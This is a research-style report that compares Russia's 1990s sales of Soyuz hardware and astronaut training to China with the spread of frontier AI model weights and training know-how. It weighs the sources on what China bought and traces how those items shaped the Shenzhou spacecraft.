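# From Soyuz to Shenzhou: what Russia's sale of crewed-spacecraft technology to China suggests about controlling the spread of frontier AI models and training know-how

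## What are the two technologies, and on what points can they be compared?

The Shenzhou spacecraft has carried Chinese astronauts into orbit since October 2003. It looks a good deal like Soyuz, the Soviet and later Russian craft that has flown crews since 1967, partly because China bought spacecraft hardware, training and advice from Russia in the 1990s, before flying a vehicle of its own. Governments now face a related problem with frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others let anyone download models that are nearly as capable, and the skill of making them spreads through papers and engineers who change jobs. In both fields, the practical questions are how much of a capability the recipient gains and how much control the original owner keeps. Technology transfer is the general name for passing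 a technical capability from one organisation or state to another, whether by sale, licence, training, copying or theft.

### A Soyuz-type spacecraft

A Soyuz consists of three modules in a row. The orbital module, at the front, gives the crew living space in orbit and has the hatch that connects to a space station. NASA's *What Is the Soyuz?* compares the amount of living space to that of a large van. The re-entry capsule, in the middle, seats up to three people for launch and landing. The rear module holds the steering engines, batteries and solar panels. Only the capsule returns to Earth, so only it needs a heat shield, which saves weight. The other two modules separate from it and burn up in the atmosphere. Shenzhou has the same three modules in the same order but is somewhat larger.

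Life support, which keeps the cabin habitable and supplies water, food and a toilet, is spread across the craft. NASA lists it in the rear module, the Canadian Space Agency's *The Soyuz spacecraft* puts it in the front one, and Anatoly Zak's site RussianSpaceWeb describes life-support systems in the capsule too. These accounts are compatible, since the capsule needs its own supply once it separates from the other modules. A statement that somebody sold "a life-support system" therefore doesn't specify which parts the buyer received.

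Docking likewise involves two separate systems. Kurs, a radar system, measures the relative motion of the two spacecraft and guides them together. The docking mechanism then joins them when a rod on the arriving Soyuz enters a cone on the station. Each system has one half on the ship and a matching half on the station, so a buyer of the ship's half also needs a craft fitted with the other half.

The other three functions protect the crew when something goes wrong, or in the last seconds of a normal flight. In 1971 the three cosmonauts of Soyuz 11 died when their cabin lost air during descent. According to RussianSpaceWeb, Soviet crews then got the Sokol, a pressure suit worn in the cabin for launch, docking, undocking and descent. Spacewalks require a different suit. The launch escape system pulls the crew's compartments away from a failing rocket, and in 1983 it saved a crew whose rocket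 had caught fire on the pad. For a soft landing, a braking parachute first slows the capsule from 230 metres per second to 80, by NASA's figures, and the main parachute then slows it to 7.3, which is still too fast. About a second before touchdown, small engines in the base fire to slow it further.

### What China had before September 1992

The Standing Committee of the Politburo, the top leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, approved China's second crewed spaceflight programme on 21 September 1992. *A Place for One's Mat* (Kulacki and Lewis, 2009) traces the first, Shuguang, to a secret meeting in March 1966. By May 1971 twenty trainees, selected from 1,840 air force pilots, had begun preparing for a flight in 1973. That September the defence minister, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash on the way to the Soviet Union after what the government called a plot against Mao. Lin had close ties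 to the air force, and Mao disbanded the astronaut corps. Shuguang continued with hardly any money and had never flown when Deng Xiaoping cancelled it in August 1978, though one Chinese source says it ended in 1975.

The satellite programme left China with much more. Between 1975 and 1987 China successfully launched nine recoverable satellites. Their large, blunt-nosed capsules had to survive re-entry, and Kulacki and Lewis point out that this let designers work on problems that a crewed capsule would also pose. The State Council Information Office's *White Paper on China's Space Activities* (2000) ranks China as the third country to master satellite recovery. China also had its own Long March rockets. In April 1984 one with a third stage that burned liquid hydrogen put a communications satellite into geostationary orbit, and from 1985 the government offered Long March launches to foreign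 customers.

All this comes from official or officially approved accounts, and Kulacki and Lewis warn that political authorities vet the Chinese histories, which makes omissions likely. The launches are more certain, because foreigners could see what was in orbit. The outline of what China still lacked for crewed flight is also fairly clear. A satellite that returns to Earth needs a heat shield and a parachute, but not cabin air, a pressure suit or an escape system, and the last three are close to what China later went to buy in Russia.

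China itself chose a capsule over a winged vehicle, and the decision was close. In July 1988 an expert committee scored a space shuttle at 84 points and a capsule at 83.69, but it chose the capsule in its May 1990 report.

### How a frontier model is made

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its behaviour depends on the strength of the connections between them. To train one, developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In the large-scale stage, called pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, describes pre-training runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised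 chips.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but unreliable behaviour. Post-training then shapes that behaviour with example answers, rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. This stage takes less computing than pre-training but a lot of human labour. Developers also use it to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Finally, they build a product around the model, with an interface and often a filter that blocks dangerous inputs or outputs. The safeguards are therefore partly in the model itself and partly in software that runs around it on the provider's machines. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

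Model weights are the numbers set during training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour, and together with the code to run them they make up a working model. They don't include a record of which data the developers threw out, which runs failed, or how they knew when to stop. That knowledge is part of training know-how, which covers the methods, data practices, code and judgement needed to produce a frontier model. Outsiders know rather little of it for the most advanced models, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes, partly because companies treat it as a trade secret.

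Developers can let others use a model without giving it to them. With hosted access, users send requests to the provider's servers and get answers back, while the weights stay on those servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines the term more strictly, requiring the developer to also supply the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the pieces a model processes), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A developer can meet this standard and still keep the training data and training code private.

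Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, which changes its behaviour at a small part of the original cost. Anyone who has the weights can do it, and some providers offer it as a hosted service. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it can be very cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned its V3 model on the outputs of its reasoning model R1 for about $10,000, excluding pre-training, and some researchers have got strong results from as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can help others get closer to it.

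### Four forms in which a technology moves

A technology can be transferred as a finished object, in documents, through people, or as a service. These forms differ in what the recipient can do immediately after the deal.

Lawyers and officials have long doubted that selling a finished object counts as transferring technology. UNCTAD's *Draft international code of conduct on the transfer of technology* (1985), a United Nations text that states never adopted, defined transfer as the passing of systematic knowledge and excluded the mere sale of goods. By then, China had already seen the limits of buying finished objects. Around 1979 it tried to buy an American communications satellite, and the Americans offered one that the manufacturer, Hughes, had built for another client, but the deal collapsed. Zhang Aiping, who ran the defence science commission, concluded that China could buy one or two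 satellites but "can't go on buying indefinitely".

Export-control law also distinguishes between documents and help from people. FAS's *Appendix 5* reproduces definitions from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among states. They list blueprints, formulae and manuals under "technical data", and instruction, training and working knowledge under "technical assistance". Either can be exported without the other, though under the definitions assistance may involve transferring data.

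The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), a report to the US Secretary of Defense, ranked detailed design and manufacturing information combined with active teaching as the most effective form of technology transfer. It found that this combination hands over nearly all of current practice in a fairly short time, while product sales usually do not transfer current design and manufacturing technology. The finding rests on the judgement of panels on four industries (airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors), and many of the panellists worked for companies that wanted fewer restrictions on selling products abroad. Still, all four panels reached it independently. For AI, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that secrecy agreements and trade-secret law can limit the disclosure of specific information but do not stop researchers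 from taking their general expertise to new employers.

A service gives the recipient only the result. A foreign company that bought a Long March launch got its satellite into orbit but was no closer to building its own rocket. Hosted access to an AI model works the same way, and it can be cut off. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts that in 2026 the US government required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that international access to the more widely used one returned only on 1 July.

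AI blurs these categories in two ways. Model weights are like a finished object in that their owner can use them without understanding how they work, but they can be copied like a document. Distillation also lets a customer turn a service into something closer to an object, by training a model on the service's answers. Neither case has an obvious counterpart in a spacecraft.

### Five points of comparison

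A fair comparison has to pair transfers of the same kind. The closest AI equivalent of a Soyuz capsule in a Chinese workshop is a downloaded set of model weights, while Russian instruction of Chinese trainees is more like an AI laboratory hiring experienced engineers from a rival. We can infer little about one of these pairs from evidence about the other.

The two technologies differ most in how hard they are to copy. A second capsule has to be built, with an aluminium-alloy shell, a titanium heat shield, parachutes and solid-fuel landing engines, and a programme needs a production line because each Soyuz flies only once. Copying a weights file takes only as long as the transfer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues on this ground that weights are more like encryption than centrifuges, and that export controls work better on material, traceable things. This is right about copying, but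 having the weights is not enough, because running a large model still takes chips and nobody can learn from a copied file how to train its successor.

The two technologies can also be compared on how much tacit knowledge a recipient needs, meaning skill that practitioners have but have not written down. The Defense Science Board called detailed know-how "hard earned and hard learned", and added that it can be taught. The amount needed may differ greatly between using a technology, modifying it and making the next version, so this report has to keep the later evidence on each separate.

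A seller's leverage depends on what the buyer still needs from it. A spacecraft maker can withhold spare parts, further units or advice. The provider of a hosted model can cut off a customer, change the model or add a filter overnight. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of this leverage, because nobody can recall the copies. In 1976 the Defense Science Board called only the release of know-how "irreversible", and it thought promises about end use gave no real control over know-how once it was released. Publishing weights is also irreversible, although the weights are a product rather than know-how.

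The last point of comparison is who gets hurt if the safety parts are missing. Without a pressure suit or a working escape system, the people most at risk are the buyer's own crew, so a state that wants its astronauts back alive has a strong reason to obtain or develop those parts. A model without safeguards can harm people who had no part in the transfer, such as the targets of a cyberattack, and a recipient who wants to carry out such attacks benefits from the lack of safeguards. If this difference holds up, a space programme's attention to safety is weak evidence that the recipient of a model will take safety seriously.

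The Soyuz purchases can suggest mechanisms and expose bad assumptions, but they cannot show how likely a particular country is to match a particular AI model by a particular date. They suggest, for example, that a buyer's existing experience with re-entry affects how useful a purchased capsule is. If China held a real capsule and still had years of work to do, then owning a specimen is not always enough to reproduce it. But the purchases are a single case, and an unrepresentative one, since people remember them because the buyer succeeded. Estimating how often such transfers work would also require a count of the buyers who obtained comparable hardware and built nothing with it. Kulacki and Lewis compared three Chinese space projects and still declined to generalise or predict, because the more they learned from Chinese sources, the less the cases resembled one another.

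## What did Russia sell to China, and was it a licence?

In the 1990s Russia sold China at least one cabin pressure suit, probably a largely empty Soyuz capsule, and apparently some docking and life-support equipment. It also trained two Chinese pilots as astronauts. There is no good evidence that Russia sold a complete Soyuz or the right to build one, although writers sometimes call the arrangement a 1995 licensing deal.

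Whether the sale was a licence affects what we can learn from it. Under a licence, the owner of a design permits someone else to make it and usually hands over drawings and instructions. If Russia had done that, Shenzhou would mainly show how much a cooperative seller can pass on. If China instead bought samples and training, its success depended far more on its own engineers.

None of the writers who describe the purchases reproduces a contract. They rely on Russian officials' comments to reporters, Chinese state newspapers, later interviews with Chinese engineers, or photographs, and they disagree about what China bought and when.

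### The agreements and the training

China and the Soviet Union hardly cooperated in space between their political split and the end of the Cold War. *中国与俄罗斯太空合作分析*, a Chinese analysis of the two countries' space relations, traces renewed cooperation to an intergovernmental agreement in 1992 and an agreement between their space ministries in 1994. China Brief's *Shenzhou and China's Space Odyssey* (2005) dates the 1994 agreement to March and says the Russian Space Agency and the China National Space Administration signed it. Citing the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, it describes a broad Russian promise to provide certain equipment, technologies, expertise and training, with no list of goods.

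The 1995 date comes from Mark Wade, who runs the online Encyclopedia Astronautica. Wade (2001), in *Shenzhou*, writes that President Jiang Zemin visited the Russian flight control centre in September 1994 and spoke of broad prospects for cooperation. In March 1995, by his account, the two sides signed a deal to transfer crewed-spacecraft technology, covering astronaut training, Soyuz capsules, life-support systems, docking systems and space suits. Wade doesn't name the signatories or a source, and he doesn't call the deal a licence. The deal's month and contents are close enough to those of the 1994 agreement that he may have the year wrong. But a commercial contract could have followed the agency agreement a year later, and the other accounts don't settle which happened.

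A third agreement is easier to date. *The China-Russia space connection*, an NBC News story, cites overseas Chinese journalists who reported that Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian Space Agency, visited China on 25 April 1996 and that the two countries signed a space cooperation agreement during his trip. Nobody disclosed its terms, but China was reported to be buying Soyuz components, including a navigation and docking subsystem. Long (2000), in *Russia Hopes China Will Seek Help In Building Its Own Space Station*, gives the same date, at two removes from the Russian newspaper Izvestia, which had described the agreement as secret. Under it, Russia offered China advice on space technology. Energia, the company that builds Soyuz, had since sold China a mock-up of a Soyuz-TM, the model then in service, and an automatic rendezvous and docking system.

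On that account, the hardware came after April 1996, not in 1995. In *China's Great Leap Upward*, written shortly before China's first crewed flight in 2003, the journalist Oberg quotes a 2002 piece in Liaowang, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, which also dates the cooperation from the 1996 agreement. A Russian newspaper and a Chinese state magazine were both closer to the parties than Wade, so 1995 is best treated as an unconfirmed date for the hardware.

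The training is the best-documented part of the transfer. Energy Daily's *China Flags Secret Russian Space Pact* (1999) carries an AFP summary of Chinese newspaper reports. The China Business Times named the trainees as Wu Jie and Li Qinglong. According to the Laodong Daily, they studied astronomy and navigation at Star City, the training centre outside Moscow, practised on Russian equipment that included components copied from the Mir space station, and learned techniques for flying Russian spacecraft. They finished in 1997 with examinations and simulations, then returned to China and became the chief instructors of its astronauts. Western writers agree about the training, though they disagree about most of the rest of the transfer. The Chinese papers had no obvious reason to invent the training, since state media were then calling Shenzhou "completely indigenous".

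Russian officials were less forthcoming. In October 1999 Koptev said that Russia was ready to cooperate on China's first crewed mission and that discussions had begun. AFP's *Russia To Help China's Manned Program* (1999) adds that he and a deputy prime minister, Ilya Klebanov, had first raised the possibility that August. By then Wu and Li had been home for about two years. Wade also describes 15 to 20 Chinese staff working in Star City that month, apparently on experiments for an aircraft that simulates weightlessness. A Russian official's public account could therefore leave out a good deal, which is a reason for caution about what such officials later told reporters.

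### Did China buy a complete Soyuz?

The best-known claim that Russia sold China Soyuz capsules comes from the Cox Report, which a select committee of the US House of Representatives published in 1999 after investigating Chinese technology acquisition. The committee wrote that China's astronauts would use "Soyuz capsules purchased during Yeltsin's visit to the PRC in April 1996", carried on a Long March 2E rocket. The chapter containing that sentence has well over a hundred notes, but none supports it.

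The committee also expected China to launch Wu and Li during 1999, for the fiftieth anniversary of Communist rule. That November, China instead launched a dummy on an upgraded rocket called the Long March 2F. Yang Liwei became the first Chinese astronaut in orbit four years later. The wrong forecast doesn't disprove a purchase, but it suggests that the committee knew little about the state of the programme and may have misreported the cooperation agreement of April 1996 as a sale of capsules. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) published a long critique of the Cox Report at Stanford, but their chapter on space covers the report's allegations about American technology, so the Soyuz claim has to be judged on other evidence.

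The first Shenzhou flight exposed disagreement among independent specialists about what Russia had sold. *China's Spaceship Is Mainly Russian* (Ingham, 1999) collected their views for AFP within days of the landing. Wade and David Baker, the editor of Jane's Space Directory, both inferred a purchase from how the spacecraft looked. Wade thought Russia had probably supplied complete capsules, with parachutes, thrusters and soft-landing systems, which China then fitted with its own electronics. He reasoned that landing systems are among the hardest parts to develop, so buying them would have saved China much time and money. Baker called the craft "off the shelf" to a very considerable extent and thought the capsule and the escape system looked exactly like those of Soyuz.

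Phillip Clark, a British specialist in the Chinese programme, saw important differences in the same pictures. He told AFP that China had acquired separate pieces of equipment, including a docking system, a life-support system and a pressure suit, and had copied, adapted or improved them. He said it was "garbage" to suggest that China had bought whole spacecraft. He estimated that Shenzhou weighed 1.5 tonnes more than Soyuz, and noted that it had two sets of solar panels instead of one and seemed to have room for four people. Some of this was wrong, or at least too high. Wade later put the difference in mass at 350 kilograms and reported space for three. But the Select Committee had itself relied on a directory Clark edited for its account of China's earlier plans, two paragraphs before its sentence about Soyuz capsules.

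By March 2001 Wade had learned that Shenzhou's capsule was 13% larger than the Soyuz capsule, which ruled out part of his first view. He concluded that it was a scaled-up copy of the Soviet shape, not Soviet hardware. The same page still includes the claim that the resemblance confirms the Cox Report, but the resemblance shows only that Chinese designers followed the Soyuz shape closely. They could have worked from a complete spacecraft, an empty shell, or a set of drawings. The difference in size rules out only that China flew a bought capsule. China could still have bought a complete one to study.

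The people who took part in the negotiations are better witnesses on that question than anyone looking at photographs. Kulacki and Lewis report that in the mid-1990s China apparently considered buying a full-scale Soyuz with its internal equipment. For the Russian side they cite a 1999 article by Anatoly Zak, in which Russian experts said that the two governments never reached a commercial agreement, that the Chinese "got bits and pieces, here and there", and that they had to do most of the work themselves. Wade cites press reports from after the first flight in which senior Russian space officials said that Energia had sold China a re-entry capsule with very little real hardware in it, in a private deal. According to reports Oberg had seen, China asked for a working Soyuz to study, but Russia's price was too high, so China bought a capsule that lacked many key systems.

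These three versions are consistent, perhaps because they come from the same few Russian officials, or even from the same article, so it is safer to count them as one piece of evidence. A second comes from Chinese participants in the programme, who broadly confirmed the early interest, although the Chinese histories that Kulacki and Lewis used don't mention any attempt to buy a Soyuz. The participants also recalled being dissatisfied with the Russians, whose behaviour one senior engineer described as patronising and opportunistic.

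Chinese engineers would want credit for their own work, and they were recalling events from years before. Russian officials might have wanted more credit for Shenzhou, but they might also have wanted to play down a sensitive export. Both groups still agree that China wanted a complete spacecraft and did not get one, and their agreement is stronger evidence than an unsourced sentence in a congressional report.

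The Liaowang article supports the same reading. It listed the fields of cooperation as "docking system installations, model spaceships, flight control, and means of life support". "Model spaceships" fits the mock-up that Izvestia reported and the nearly empty capsule that the Russian officials described better than it fits working vehicles. The passage is more believable because an official magazine was crediting Russia with help of "momentous significance", despite the usual emphasis on self-reliance. But a list of fields doesn't establish that China bought hardware in each of them. China Brief gives the same list in nearly the same words and cites Oberg's magazine article close by, so it isn't a separate confirmation.

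Brian Harvey, who has written histories of the Chinese programme, also thinks the borrowing was limited. In remarks that Oberg quotes, he attributed the belief in wholesale copying to a Western notion that China couldn't master such technology, and said China chose carefully what to borrow. His judgement is about the whole programme and doesn't identify particular purchases. Kulacki and Lewis also repeat an anecdote from a Chinese history. In April 2001 Wang Yongzhi, a chief designer in the crewed programme, presented Shenzhou at his old institute in Moscow. His former teacher Vasily Mishin, who had once led the Soviet bureau that built Soyuz, reportedly remarked from the audience that Shenzhou was not Soyuz.

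The most likely purchase is therefore a capsule or full-size mock-up from Energia with most of its equipment missing. One report's "re-entry capsule" and another's "mock-up of a Soyuz-TM" may be the same object. Oberg also mentions that an uncrewed Soyuz-type capsule possibly went off course early in the space age and crashed in China, so China may also have had a capsule it did not buy.

### The smaller items and their prices

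The pressure suit is the only item with a price from a traceable source. Wade states in *Chinese Space Suit*, a page of Encyclopedia Astronautica, that the Russian institute Zvezda sold China a single Sokol in April 1992 for $50,000 in cash. Chinese engineers reverse-engineered it, and their own suits then cost $15,000 each. The $50,000 figure has little support. The page gives only one numbered bibliography entry, and the version in an older copy of the site, which Wade stopped updating in October 2001, had no price, date or seller. It had only a remark that the later Chinese suits resembled the Sokol "after a technology agreement with Russia". In 2001 Wade was also listing suits as part of the March 1995 deal. He may have found better information afterwards, or China may have acquired suits twice.

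An early cash sale in April 1992 is plausible. The Soviet Union had collapsed four months before, and Baker told AFP that the collapse gave Moscow, or its "disenfranchised engineers", a financial reason to sell. The buyers would have been preparing for a crewed programme that the Politburo did not approve until five months later. The sale may also have come before the first intergovernmental agreement, in which case it can't have been part of one. There is much less doubt that China had a Sokol. Clark listed a pressure suit among the acquisitions, and Oberg described the Chinese suit as an exact copy down to the stitching and colours, although he wrote of "samples" rather than a single suit.

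The docking equipment is harder to identify, because "docking system" can mean the docking mechanism, the rendezvous sensors, or both. Wade's list specifies an androgynous mechanism. Unlike the usual rod and cone, its two halves are alike, so any two craft fitted with it can join. Oberg thought he saw the APAS-89, a Russian androgynous mechanism, in photographs of Shenzhou. Wade, working from a scale model and film of the first flight, found what looked like a rack of instruments where the docking unit should have been. Neither observation proves a sale. The automatic rendezvous system that Izvestia reported is a separate item. Kurs is the obvious candidate, but neither Long nor the NBC story names it.

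Life support appears in Clark's list, in Wade's and in the Liaowang article. None of them specifies which parts China received.

China supposedly also paid $800,000 for a launch-escape motor that turned out to be empty on delivery. This could be true, since a seller might well deliver a motor without its solid fuel, but the story has no traceable source. Wade, Clark and Oberg don't mention it, and neither do Kulacki and Lewis.

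| Item | Reported date | Reported price | Condition on delivery | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokol suit | April 1992, or under a 1995 deal | $50,000 for one | Complete | Strong for the acquisition; the 1992 date and the price rest on Wade alone |
| Re-entry capsule or Soyuz-TM mock-up | 1995 (Wade) or after April 1996 (Long) | Not known | Most equipment missing | Fairly strong: Russian accounts, with partial Chinese support |
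| Life-support system | 1995 or later | Not known | Not known; parts unspecified | Moderate: Clark in Ingham, Liaowang in Oberg, and Wade |
| Docking mechanism | 1995 or later | Not known | Not known | Moderate: the same three, but only Wade specifies the type |
| Automatic rendezvous system, possibly Kurs | After April 1996 | Not known | Not known | Weak to moderate: second-hand press reports in Long and *The China-Russia space connection* |
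| Launch-escape motor | Not known | $800,000 | Empty | Very weak: no traceable source |
| Training of Wu Jie and Li Qinglong | 1996 to 1997 | Not known | Full course with examinations | Strong: Chinese newspapers in Energy Daily, and all the Western accounts |

Only one of the seven rows has a sourced price, so China's total spending is unknown. China does seem to have made a habit of acquiring single examples. It acquired at least one Russian RD-120 engine for its rocket programme during the 1990s, and the Select Committee did cite a source for this.

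### Was it a licence?

No production licence for Soyuz or any of its parts has turned up. Such a licence would identify the design, grant China the right to build it, and probably set a fee and limits on resale. None of the accounts quotes or cites one, or mentions a royalty. Even Wade, whose description of the 1995 deal is the broadest, writes only of transferring technology.

The record does contain other kinds of arrangement. The agreements of 1992, 1994 and 1996 set up cooperation between governments and their space agencies. The suit and the capsule were sold as goods. The course at Star City was a service of the kind that export-control law calls technical assistance. It taught two men to fly a spacecraft but gave nobody permission to manufacture one.

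Later dealings had a similar structure. In March 2000, according to Long, the two countries were preparing 36 agreements on the transfer of space-station technology, of which eleven were ready to sign as commercial contracts. Evidently a general agreement transferred nothing by itself, and the parties negotiated the particulars one by one. *Chinese Spacesuit Analysis*, a presentation by a NASA contractor (Croog 2010), describes a contract signed in April 2004 under which a Russian company sold China spacewalk equipment, including three Orlan suits. A count of units like this is typical of a purchase of finished goods.

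China's conduct in the 1990s also fits purchases better than a licence. China took apart its only Sokol suit, which a licensed manufacturer would have had little reason to do because it would expect to receive drawings. Shenzhou's capsule also differs in size from the Soyuz capsule, while one built under licence would presumably have been the same size. When Chinese rocket engineers wanted advice on part of the escape system, the Russians quoted a separate price of $10 million, which suggests that China had no general right to technical help.

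None of this is conclusive. The 1996 agreement was secret and could include a clause on production rights, as could some contract with Energia or Zvezda. A licence for one component would also be easier to overlook than a licence for the whole vehicle. Nor does the lack of a known licence make the copying unlawful, because nobody has published the terms on which Zvezda sold the suit, and they may not have mentioned copying. But calling the transfer a licence implies that Russia granted a particular right, and there is no known evidence that it did. The available evidence shows only that China bought separate items and a course of training.

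## How did the purchased items become Chinese systems?

There is no good evidence that China ever flew the hardware it bought from Russia in the 1990s. Its engineers studied the purchases and built their own equipment. They reproduced the cabin suit almost unchanged, enlarged the capsule, kept the basic design of a Russian docking mechanism and developed new sensors to guide the ships together. The first purchased item known to have flown, in 2008, was a spacewalk suit from a second round of deals.

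An item counts as copied if the Chinese version keeps nearly all of the original design. It counts as modified if the basic design survives but its size, parts or functions change, and as replaced if Chinese engineers designed their own equipment to do the same job. The classification is rough because much of the evidence is photographs and published specifications, which reveal little about the inside of the equipment.

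### The cabin pressure suit

The fullest history of the suit is a cover story in Go Taikonauts! (2011), an English-language magazine about the Chinese space programme. It gives the same date and $50,000 price as Wade, and adds that the delegation had only $20,000, so the Chinese embassy took the rest from its living expenses. This detail makes the 1992 purchase more credible, although Wade may have drawn on the same recollections as the magazine.

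The buyers came from Institute 507, the space-medicine institute in charge of suits, life support and astronaut training. Its staff had learned from foreign suits before. In 1963 a predecessor institute bought two Soviet high-altitude suits made for MiG-21 pilots. It later compared them with two American suits recovered from wrecked spy planes and designed a suit that combined the advantages of both, but the air force preferred a copy of the MiG-21 suit. For the abandoned Shuguang programme, Institute 507 built two cabin suits with press photographs of American astronauts as almost its only reference.

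Back in Beijing, the engineers took the Sokol apart. Their Shuguang suit had its own circulation unit to control temperature and humidity, but the Sokol worked without one. It pumped air from outside into the upper part of the suit, which kept the oxygen level high around the wearer's head. The helmet and gloves were also simpler to use. According to Go Taikonauts!, the engineers fully understood the Russian design only because they had worked on the Shuguang suit.

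The Chinese suit kept most of that design. In normal flight the astronaut leaves the visor open and breathes cabin air. If the cabin loses pressure, an emergency supply feeds 21 litres of oxygen a minute into the closed suit. The supply keeps the suit at 39 kilopascals, more than a third of sea-level pressure, for three hours, and then at 28 kilopascals for another three hours.

Oberg called the suit an exact copy, which is slightly too strong. The engineers redesigned the ankle restraint and the chest shield, and they used Chinese materials and manufacturing processes. They made some of the changes because they knew the Russians would quickly recognise an exact copy. The magazine's admission of this is more believable than its general defence of the engineers, because it wanted to show that the suit was more than a simple copy. The differences are hard to see from outside, and in a 2010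 presentation to NASA engineers Croog called the Chinese cabin suit a Sokol. The suit belongs among the copied items, but the institute still took until 1999 to qualify it for flight.

### The capsule and the rest of the spacecraft

Shenzhou's layout owes more to Soyuz in general than to the particular capsule China bought. After choosing a capsule over a winged vehicle, the planners argued about how many modules the spacecraft should have. Wang Yongzhi wanted three, as in the Soyuz-TM, because the front module could stay in orbit for experiments and serve as a docking target. Others wanted two, which they considered safer and which would allow a simpler escape system. Ren Xinmin, a senior rocket engineer, broke the tied vote in favour of three. The programme was testing parachutes by late 1994, before any reported date for the purchase of a Soyuz capsule, so the Chinese design was under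 way before the purchased shell arrived, though the shell may have helped with details.

According to Xinmin Weekly (2021), Shenzhou's designers aimed directly at the third generation of Soyuz because it was the most advanced and its technology was mature. Shenzhou also uses lifting re-entry, in which the capsule meets the airflow at a slight angle and generates some lift, so it can steer towards its landing site and the crew feels a lower peak force. Soyuz had used this technique for decades, and Xinmin Weekly counts it as an advance only in comparison with the first Soviet and American test craft.

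Shenzhou's re-entry capsule is a modified version of the Soyuz capsule. Spaceflight101's *Shenzhou Spacecraft Overview* lists a diameter of 2.52 metres and six cubic metres of habitable space. The capsule has the same bell shape as the Soyuz capsule but is larger. Its seats are derived from Soyuz seats, and its landing sequence is very similar, with parachutes and then small rockets.

The two spacecraft differ more in their overall specifications. The Soyuz figures below are for the current version, Soyuz MS.

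| | Shenzhou | Soyuz MS |
|---|---|---|
| Launch mass | About 8,000 kg | 7,290 kg |
| Habitable volume | 14 m³ | 10 m³ |
| Main engines | Four, of 2,500 newtons each | One |
| Electrical power | About 1 kW on average; later craft can supply over 1.8 kW | 0.6 kW on average |

Shenzhou is about 10% heavier than Soyuz but has 40% more room. Wade's smaller difference in mass, 350 kilograms, probably reflects earlier versions of both craft. The power figures are only roughly comparable, because one is an average and the other is the load the system can supply, but Shenzhou has a clear advantage on either measure. Its main solar panels turn to follow the Sun, while those on Soyuz are fixed. According to Spaceflight101, Shenzhou could make its braking burn with only one of its four engines working. The engines and main panels are on the rear module, so the designers would have learned little about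 either from a purchased re-entry capsule.

Shenzhou differed most clearly from Soyuz in its orbital module. On Soyuz this module is useless once the crew has left it, because it has no solar panels or flight control of its own. On Shenzhou 2 to 6 it had both, along with sixteen small thrusters and their fuel. The returning spacecraft released the module before firing its braking engines, so the module stayed in orbit. Ground controllers then ran it as a small satellite for up to several months. It was designed to last 200 days, ten times as long as the other two modules.

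This was a real design change, because the module needed a second set of power, control and communications equipment to work after the rest of the spacecraft had gone. Chinese officials gave two purposes for it. One official told the press after the first crewed flight that the module could carry out experiments as a satellite. Another, whom Oberg quotes, said it would lay the foundation for docking, which observers took to mean that a later Shenzhou would dock with a module left in orbit.

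No Shenzhou ever did so. Shenzhou 7's module lost its solar panels and thrusters to save weight for a crew of three and their spacewalk equipment. Zhang Bainan and colleagues (2009), from the academy that builds Shenzhou, describe turning the module into an airlock instead. They redesigned its heat control, voice links and system for releasing and restoring air, added onboard support for the spacewalk suits, and kept it usable as living space for three. An organisation that could only reproduce a Soyuz would have struggled to make either change.

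### Life support

Life support is the hardest item to trace, because without a list of the Russian parts nobody can compare them with Shenzhou's. eoPortal's *Tiangong* names Institute 507 as the developer of Shenzhou's system. The institute's predecessors had begun work on life support in the late 1950s, and in 1990 it ran an experiment in which three guinea pigs lived in orbit for five and a half days aboard a recoverable satellite. Shenzhou and Soyuz both use a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen for cabin air, but this is weak evidence of Russian influence because most spacecraft do the same.

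China tested the life-support system over several flights. Shenzhou 2, in January 2001, was the first to carry life-support equipment, and Oberg writes that it also carried a monkey, a dog and a rabbit. Shenzhou 3, launched in March 2002, carried an instrumented mannequin that simulated human metabolism. Such a mannequin puts a known, human-sized load on the cabin air, so engineers can measure how well the system works before a crew flies. Before Shenzhou 4 launched in December 2002, astronauts reportedly sat in the capsule for part of the countdown and climbed out a few hours before launch.

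China tested the complete system itself, but a copied system would have needed the same testing, so the tests don't show where the design came from. Institute 507 most likely developed the system with Russian equipment to study, but the evidence doesn't show whether it modified that equipment or replaced it.

### The docking mechanism and its sensors

The Chinese docking mechanism descends, through Russia, from a joint American and Soviet project. In 1975 an Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soyuz, and neither side wanted to depend on the other's hardware or accept the passive role. The Space Review's *A history of the APAS docking system* describes the compromise, an androgynous mechanism (APAS is the Russian abbreviation) in which either craft could take the active role. Each country built its own version to a common standard.

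A year later a team at Energia under Vladimir Syromyatnikov began work on a successor, which it presented in Paris in 1989 as the APAS-89. The metal petals that line up the two craft had pointed outwards in 1975 but now pointed inwards, which left the outer rim free for sensors and connectors. The unit weighed about 300 kilograms, 120 more than the rod-and-cone mechanism on Soyuz, and had a passage 80 centimetres wide.

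To dock, the active craft extends a ring with three petals, which slide between the other craft's petals until latches catch. Screws and dampers absorb the remaining motion. The ring then pulls the two craft together, and twelve latches around the collar lock them into an airtight joint.

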